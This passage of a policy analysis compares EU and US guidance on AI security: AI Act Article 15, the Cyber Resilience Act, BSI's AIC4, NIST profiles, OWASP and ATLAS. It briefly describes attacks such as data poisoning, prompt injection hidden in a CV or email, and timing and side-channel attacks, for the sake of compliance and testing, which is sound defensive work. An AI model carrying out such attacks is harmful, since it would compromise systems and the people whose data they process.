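The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices, will apply in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first high-risk rules. If a product falls under both laws, its maker can meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by fulfilling the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and showing in the declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires.

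The preamble of the Cyber Resilience Act still expects makers of high-risk AI products to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessments. A company that only patched its software and encrypted its connections would have a weak case for compliance.

Whether the recruitment company can use the bridge depends on how it sells the software. The Cyber Resilience Act treats a program that customers install as a product, but generally not a service they use only through a browser, unless that service supports a function of another product. The Act excludes medical devices and cars because they have their own rules.

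The first standard for this law came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The standard sets generic principles from design to the end of support. The Commission mentions product types such as routers, browsers, operating systems and password managers, but not AI systems. Providers will therefore still need prEN 18282 or a similar standard for Article 15.

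### Can AI be certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme?

Under the AI Act, a system certified under the EU Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet Article 15, as far as the certificate covers that article's requirements. ENISA prepares the certification schemes, but none exists specifically for AI.

In ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the management board praised certification work on the digital identity wallet, 5G network equipment and the scheme for IT products based on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating security. ENISA also began preparing a scheme for managed security services in 2025.

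In a 2023 report on standardisation, ENISA argued that because AI is essentially software, general standards such as ISO 27001 can reduce many of its risks if organisations get guidance on applying them to AI. It also found gaps that these standards don't fill. On this view, an existing scheme could probably cover the ordinary parts of the recruitment software, such as its login system and encryption. Certifying that the model resists poisoning would be much harder, because evaluators have no agreed method for proving it.

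In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the Cybersecurity Act, including its certification framework (European Commission, *Impact Assessment Report*, 2026). Until legislators decide on the proposal, certification through ENISA remains legally possible, but AI companies can hardly use it.

### BSI's audit criteria for AI cloud services

BSI tried a different approach before the AI Act existed. In February 2021 it published the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue, known as AIC4, for cloud services that use machine learning. The criteria cover seven areas:

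- security and robustness
- performance and functionality
- reliability
- data quality
- data management
- explainability
- bias

AIC4 adds to C5, BSI's general criteria for cloud security, and assumes that the provider meets those too. Independent auditors, not BSI, examine the service under an international standard for assurance work and write a report for the provider. The auditors are usually public accountants. A type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed at a given date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of several months.

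For security, AIC4 requires the provider to assess the threats to its service, test the model against attacks and introduce countermeasures. The auditor checks that the provider does this properly, but doesn't certify that the model is secure. For a type 2 report, an outsider examines what the company did over several months, which doesn't happen in self-assessment under the AI Act. But BSI designed AIC4 before LLM chatbots became widespread, for services with more predictable tasks.

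German law generally requires health providers and insurers that process patient data in the cloud to use a service with a C5 report, whereas AIC4 is voluntary. Cloud providers usually share audit reports with customers in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many services have passed an AIC4 audit. In France, SecNumCloud similarly gains influence because the state must use it for certain sensitive data.

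### The American routes

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15. NIST is connecting AI to documents that security teams already use. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* lists three focus areas, which are securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft's tables suggest a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in the framework. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to release a fuller public draft next.

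The recruitment company could use the profile to plan its security programme, but it would still need the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to decide which attacks to test, because the profile classifies desired outcomes, not attacks.

The control overlays may have more practical force. NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls that federal agencies have to apply, and an overlay adapts the selection to a particular situation. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. An agency that adopted one could require its suppliers by contract to apply the controls. That would be the closest American counterpart to a harmonised standard, though it would apply only to those who do business with the government.

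State laws mostly refer to risk management rather than lists of attacks. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they take national and international standards into account and how they protect unreleased model weights, but it contains no list of attacks. Under Texas's AI law, a company that finds and fixes a violation through an internal review may have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. That profile discusses prompt injection and data poisoning, so NIST's vocabulary can indirectly affect a court case in Texas.

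Private contracts can do the same with OWASP's lists, and there is a precedent in the payment card industry. The industry's security standard once cited OWASP's guidance as an example of best practice for developers, and card companies enforce that standard through their contracts with merchants and banks.

A customer's contract with the recruitment company might require tests against "the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications". This is too vague to enforce, and there is no simple pass or fail test for excessive agency, one of the listed risks. A better clause would name the 2026 edition, assume an attacker who controls the CV but not the software, set a minimum number of attempts, and require retesting after every change of model.

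### Does certifying against a list help?

One objection is that a fixed list becomes outdated, and Article 15 provides some evidence for this. The Commission's 2021 proposal named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Legislators added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks before they adopted the Act in 2024, but they left out prompt injection, which OWASP had ranked first in 2023. The standard has also been slow. If it appears in January 2027, it will be 44 months after the Commission requested it, whereas MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

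Critics can also argue that a certificate gives false assurance. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 hidden instructions on the recruitment software and none works. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, all 1,000 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot confidently rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation applies only if the attacker uses the same kinds of instructions as the tester. The test provides little evidence about his chances with a new kind.

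A CE marking looks the same whether the provider ran ten tests or 10,000, so a customer may not know how thoroughly a system was tested. The customer may also not know that providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance.

The argument for legal enforcement is that lists nobody enforces change little. Prompt injection has topped OWASP's LLM list in every edition, yet companies still give assistants broad permissions and let them read untrusted documents. The risk of a fine gives providers a reason to pay for tests, and a duty to document their choices creates a record that an authority can examine after an incident. The difference between C5 and AIC4 supports this argument, since hospitals have a legal reason to ask for C5 but not for AIC4.

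How well the reply works depends on what the authorities enforce. If they accept 25 completed cells as proof of security, the critics will be right. The draft standard gives the authorities grounds to ask for more, because it requires a provider to look for threats that apply to its own system and to test again when the system changes. AIC4's emphasis on the provider's process has the same advantage. A duty to look for new attacks goes out of date more slowly than a list of attacks, but it is harder to audit, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company looked hard enough.

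Regular updates to the standard would help, but the legal mechanism slows them down. The Commission cites a dated edition, so an improved edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too. Until then, a provider has to find newer test cases elsewhere, for example in ATLAS. Nobody can yet say whether the law improves security in practice, because its high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

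## Does European guidance add concepts or restate American ones?

A European document could add to American texts by naming a new attack, sorting known attacks by a new principle, or requiring organisations to do something new. It can do one of these without the others. ANSSI, for instance, describes few attacks that would be new to an American reader, but it sets rules that NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS do not contain.

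A fair comparison also has to include American guidance on ordinary IT security, because European agencies took many ideas from that field. An American rule about cloud services or risk assessment counts as an earlier counterpart even if it does not mention AI models.

### Where the shared vocabulary came from

University researchers described most of these attacks before any agency classified them. In 2006, a group at Berkeley sorted attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker influences training, what kind of harm results and how targeted the attack is. NIST's dimensions for stage and goal are similar.

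Much of the later work was European. In 2012, Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, with Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov of the University of Tübingen, showed how to poison a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. A year later, a larger group from the same two universities described how to evade deployed classifiers. In 2023, researchers in Saarbrücken published the paper on indirect prompt injection that both ANSSI and BSI cite. Nelson had previously worked at Berkeley on the experiment that made a spam filter useless by training it on ordinary words, so even one researcher's career can span "American" and "European" ideas.

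The public schemes came later and drew on this research and on each other.

| Date | Document | Link to other work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | NIST's draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning | Research literature |
| October 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, by Microsoft, MITRE and others | Structure of ATT&CK; became ATLAS in 2021 |
| December 2020 | ENISA's threat landscape | Cites the NIST draft and the Threat Matrix |
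| December 2021 | ENISA's report on machine learning | Has an "oracle" class, as the NIST draft did |
| 2022 | CNIL's short taxonomy | Source of ANSSI's three categories |
| January 2024 | NIST's 2023 edition | Successor to the 2019 draft |
| April 2024 | ANSSI's guide | Attack categories from CNIL |
| February 2026 | French white paper | Attacks from NIST, ATLAS and OWASP |

In 2020, ENISA considered introducing its own terminology but decided against it because it would have duplicated existing work. It instead followed definitions from eight bodies. Five were European, including the European Commission's expert group on AI and the European Defence Agency, two were American (NIST and MITRE), and the other was ISO. ENISA cited MITRE's Threat Matrix within two months of its release, so it was following American work closely. But the properties it considers specific to AI, such as explainability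 and accountability, come from the Commission's expert group.

NIST's 2019 draft used "oracle" for attacks in which the attacker queries a model and studies its answers. NIST later sorted these attacks by purpose and dropped the category, but ENISA used the word for one of its six classes in 2021, and a French working group was still using it in 2026. ENISA probably took the term from the NIST draft, which it had cited in 2020, though someone who read only these European texts might think the concept was European.

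### What the citations show

Citation counts are an obvious way to measure American influence.

| Text | What the count covers | NIST | MITRE | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2020 | 65 footnotes, up to the end of the conclusions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ANSSI, 2024 | 33 entries in the bibliography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, 2026 | Four sources for the attack taxonomy | 1 | 1 | 2 |

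BSI's report on generative AI also cites NIST and OWASP, but most of its sources are research papers, so counting the institutions it cites would be a poor way to find out where its ideas come from.

ANSSI's citation figures are misleading because none of the American entries supports its attack categories. Two of the four NIST entries are a list of source code analysis tools and a framework for secure software development. The OWASP entry is also a list of source code analysis tools. The other two NIST entries are the AI Risk Management Framework and the 2023 edition of the attack taxonomy. ANSSI cites these two together in a single passage that points readers to sources on subjects the guide leaves out, such as ethics and personal data.

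CNIL is the main source of concepts, supplying the attack categories and the definition of explicability. French public bodies account for 21 of the 33 entries, and ANSSI wrote 16 of those.

The counts can also understate American influence. ANSSI lists the 2023 guidelines for secure AI development under the British NCSC alone, although the American agency CISA issued them jointly. About 20 of ENISA's footnotes cite EU institutions and agencies, but mostly for policy background or definitions of AI, so they are weak evidence of where the threats it lists came from.

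### The French white paper's taxonomy

The attack taxonomy by Campus Cyber and Hub France IA is the clearest case of American material in a European structure. It has three levels:

1. The phase of the lifecycle. The working group uses the OECD's seven phases and places ANSSI's three phases above them.
2. The family of attack, which groups attacks with similar mechanisms, aims or effects.
3. The specific attack, with a description, its consequences, ways of detecting it and countermeasures.

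If a criminal inserts fraudulent transactions into the reference data for a fraud detection model, the French taxonomy classifies the attack first under data collection and processing, which falls within ANSSI's training phase, then under the poisoning family, and finally as data poisoning. Each attack also has a practical sheet that lists the corresponding ATLAS tactics, so an analyst can move from the French taxonomy to the American catalogue.

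The working group lists four sources for the attacks, all American: NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS, and OWASP's lists for LLM applications and machine learning. It summarizes ANSSI's 35 recommendations separately, but names neither ANSSI nor ENISA's list of 74 threats as a source for its attack taxonomy.

Restating other people's definitions can carry over their mistakes. In its summary of OWASP's machine learning list, the working group defines membership inference as manipulating training data so that a model exposes sensitive information. This is wrong, because the attacker only needs to query the model. The working group gives the correct meaning later in the document. In describing NIST's 2025 edition, it also uses the 2023 name, "abuse", for the fourth attacker goal.

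The working group also offers a simpler division into poisoning, manipulation and oracle attacks. This seems to combine the research term "poisoning" with "manipulation" from CNIL and ANSSI and "oracle" from ENISA and the old NIST draft. The group puts attacks that overload a model with requests under oracle attacks, whereas ANSSI classifies denial of service through malicious queries as manipulation. A French company could therefore find the same attack classified in two ways within European guidance.

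### What the French working group added

The French contribution is mostly in the ratings on the practical sheets. Each attack gets a score from 1 to 3 for impact and another for technical ease:

impact = (availability + integrity + confidentiality + reliability) ÷ 4

technical ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) ÷ 5

The working group rounds the results to a whole number. A high ease score means the attack is easy, so an attack that takes only a few hours gets 3 for time. Manipulating the data used to retrain a public chatbot scores 3 on all five criteria. The group took its levels for availability, integrity and confidentiality from CVSS, an international system for rating software vulnerabilities. Reliability, meaning whether the system still gives correct results and does its intended job, is the group's own proposal, since neither ISO nor ANSSI defines it.

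The averages depend heavily on whether a rater marks an unaffected criterion "not applicable" or scores it low, and the rules leave that choice open. The working group treats a criterion as "not applicable" if an attack has no bearing on it, and leaves it out of the average. In its example, model theft affects only confidentiality, so if the damage to confidentiality is high, the impact is 3. But a low score for availability also means that the attack doesn't seem to affect availability. If a rater gave the other three criteria a 1 instead, the impact would be (1 + 1 + 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, so the same theft can count as either high or medium impact.

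The five criteria for ease help a small company identify which attackers it needs to worry about. They closely resemble the factors that evaluators use to rate "attack potential" under the Common Criteria, which merged older European and North American schemes. OWASP has also long published a risk rating method that averages scores for likelihood and impact. The ratings are therefore new in this taxonomy, but similar ones were already established in security.

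The working group left out several of the best candidates for a European concept. Its taxonomy excludes design errors and bias, so it does not cover ENISA's accidental failures. The group considers an attack's effect on traceability partly under integrity, whereas ANSSI treats traceability as a separate property. It describes and warns about attacks on agents but had not yet added them to the taxonomy, and it does not use ANSSI's limits on automated actions as a category. If French practitioners who know ANSSI's guide well don't use these ideas to classify attacks, the ideas probably work better as advice.

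### European influence on American documents

European organisations have also shaped the American schemes. Bosch and Airbus contributed to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and Airbus had a seat on ENISA's working group at about the same time. Siemens later took part in the project that expanded ATLAS. John Sotiropoulos, who helped lead OWASP's work on agents, works for the Northern Irish company Kainos.

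The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy has a co-author from the UK AI Security Institute, so a European government helped write the text that European agencies supposedly copy. Because the UK is not in the EU, this is little evidence of EU influence.

OWASP's AI Exchange, a collection of guidance on AI security, shows how hard it can be to tell whether European guidance borrowed from American guidance or the reverse. Rob van der Veer, a Dutch engineer, founded it within OWASP, an American foundation. Its contributors have supplied text to ISO's work on AI security and to the European standard for Article 15 of the AI Act. If that standard and an OWASP document describe a threat in the same way, it may be because the same people worked on both.

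ANSSI co-signed the British and American guidelines of November 2023, and several agencies on both continents have since issued joint advice. Joint guidance makes either side less likely to develop a separate vocabulary, because every signatory has to accept the wording.

### Testing the candidates

The table shows the closest earlier American counterpart for each candidate, including those from outside AI. "Partly" means that the European text extends an existing idea or applies it in a new setting.

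| Candidate | Test it could pass | Earlier American counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's assets | New way of sorting | Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling | Partly |
| ENISA's accidental failures | New way of sorting | NIST's general risk assessment guide, 2012 | Partly |
| BSI's broad use of "evasion" | New way of sorting | No close counterpart in NIST's, MITRE's or OWASP's schemes | Yes, but of limited use |
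| ANSSI's traceability | New requirement | US Defense Department's AI principles, 2020 | Partly |
| Limits on automated action | New requirement | OWASP's first LLM list, 2023 | Partly |
| Trusted hosting | New requirement | Rules for federal cloud services and defence contractors | Partly |
| Attack types in Article 15 | New requirement | None at federal level | Yes |

None of these candidates is a new attack, but some individual entries are better candidates. ENISA describes an attack on the index a system uses to find data. The attacker measures how long public items take to reach before and after adding them, and infers the presence and size of items he isn't allowed to see. ENISA also lists schema poisoning, in which someone alters the description of how a dataset is organised so that the software reading it goes wrong. NIST's index has no separate class for either attack.

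ANSSI recommends protection against side-channel attacks (R17), which use clues such as timing or energy consumption and could let an attacker reconstruct a response that a model gave to somebody else. NIST's index has no separate class for these attacks. ANSSI says that most of them are not specific to AI, and it cites a research paper for the version that is. Both European agencies noticed attacks that NIST left out of its index, which is useful to testers, but they found them in existing literature.

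Few agencies or foundations invent attacks. Like their European counterparts, the American publishers mostly describe attacks that others discovered, although MITRE's investigations of agent incidents come closer to first-hand discovery.

### How new are the European ways of sorting?

ENISA's method of starting from assets belongs to an older tradition of threat modelling. ENISA names Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types such as tampering and denial of service, as one of the most prominent methods. Earlier American guidance also covered accidents. NIST's general guide to risk assessment divided threat sources into adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental in 2012, and ENISA's eight groups largely overlap with these. Microsoft applied a similar distinction to machine learning in November 2019, when it published a list of intentional and unintentional failures.

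ENISA's contribution was to combine these older ideas in a useful way for AI. A hospital could use ENISA's report to look up the threats to its training data, including both theft and employee carelessness, which it couldn't do with NIST's attack taxonomy.

BSI's broad use of "evasion" is new but not very informative, because it groups attacks whose defences have little in common. It covers both a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign and a sentence hidden in an email to manipulate an AI assistant. Adversarial training on images does little to protect the assistant, and limiting the assistant's permissions does nothing to stop a sticker from fooling a camera.

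BSI's division of generative AI risks into proper use, misuse and attacks is a stronger candidate for an added concept. OWASP's list contains risks of all three kinds but doesn't separate them, and NIST's attack taxonomy excludes most risks from proper use. A company can use BSI's division to assign work, such as staff training for automation bias, usage rules for misuse and security testing for attacks. The idea that harm can come from accidents or malice is not European, but BSI uses it to sort individual risks in a way that the American schemes in this comparison do not.

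### How new are the European requirements?

Traceability is a sensible requirement with no single national origin. The US Defense Department made "traceable" one of its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists accountability and explainability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. French security practitioners have long added traceability, or proof, to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and ANSSI applied this practice to attacks on generative AI.

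ANSSI's limits on automated action also came after an American equivalent. In August 2023, eight months before ANSSI published R9, OWASP's first list for LLM applications included excessive agency and recommended human approval for actions. The French data protection law of 1978 is an even older European precedent. It barred decisions that judged a person's behaviour based solely on an automated profile, but ANSSI doesn't cite it in its guide.

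R9 is still firmer than OWASP's advice. OWASP offers human approval as one of several ways to reduce a risk, while ANSSI names actions that the system must not be able to carry out by itself. An auditor can more easily check whether an assistant is technically able to make a bank transfer than whether a company has "reduced" excessive agency.

The American counterparts to ANSSI's advice on trusted hosting come from outside AI. Since 2011 the US government has run FedRAMP, a programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. American companies with classified defence contracts are also subject to rules on foreign ownership, control or influence, so the idea that a supplier's owners can be a security risk is well established in US policy. ANSSI's addition was to put that idea in a guide to generative AI and to recommend applying it beyond classified work, to any organisation that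 processes sensitive data in a public cloud.

The five threats in Article 15 of the EU AI Act are the only possible European addition without a US federal counterpart. Their names came from research, so only the legal duty to address them is new.

### The case that European texts mostly translate

Nearly all the attacks in BSI's, ANSSI's and ENISA's documents also appear in NIST, ATLAS and OWASP. The French white paper shows this most clearly, because it takes its attacks from American sources even though European taxonomies were available. ETSI's standard and the EU data protection board's opinion on anonymous models also cite American publishers. ATLAS changes faster than any of the European texts, so readers who wait for a European version may get an outdated list.

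The best reply to the critics is that similar content doesn't prove copying. Both sides drew on the same research, some of it from Cagliari, Tübingen and Saarbrücken. ANSSI took its categories from CNIL, and BSI based its classes on a study of the literature. This reply is convincing about where the ideas came from, but it doesn't show that the Munich engineer would learn anything new about attacks from a European text. On that narrower point, the critics are mostly right.

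European guidance is also useful for its language and authority, even when it adds no new concepts. A small town's IT manager may read German guidance from BSI but not a long technical document in English, and a French ministry can cite an ANSSI recommendation in a contract more easily than a page of NIST's taxonomy.

### The case that European texts add something

The argument that European guidance adds something rests on what an organisation has to do. The American catalogues don't include advice to separate training from production, keep an assistant away from bank transfers or consider who owns a cloud provider. A provider of recruitment software could know every technique in ATLAS and still not know that it must document its measures against data poisoning by December 2027.

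The main weakness of this argument is that it compares American catalogues of attacks with European rulebooks, which naturally contain more rules. The comparison should also include NIST's control catalogue with its proposed AI overlays, FedRAMP and CISA's joint guidance, and adding them removes much of the difference.

The European documents still make two narrower but solid additions. Article 15 applies to private companies whether or not they sell to the government, and no US federal rule does the same for a list of AI attacks. ANSSI's hosting advice also goes further than the American AI guidance in this comparison, although it is a French position, not an EU-wide one.

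### Why requirements decide the question

Almost no publisher on either side introduces new attack classes, so looking for them can't settle whether European guidance adds concepts. There are real differences in how publishers sort threats, such as BSI's separation of misuse from attacks, but a team that records the facts of an incident can usually convert one set of labels into another. Converting labels can't replace a requirement, because a requirement changes what an organisation builds, buys or has to prove.

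Without the European texts, the recruitment company would still test for poisoning and prompt injection using American lists, and its incident reports would use different words. But it would have no legal duty to prepare evidence on the five threats in Article 15. A French ministry with a chatbot for sensitive files might choose a different cloud provider, and a ministry that has adopted R9 might let an assistant reconfigure its network. European guidance therefore does add to American guidance, but the additions are few and rest mostly on shared knowledge about attacks.
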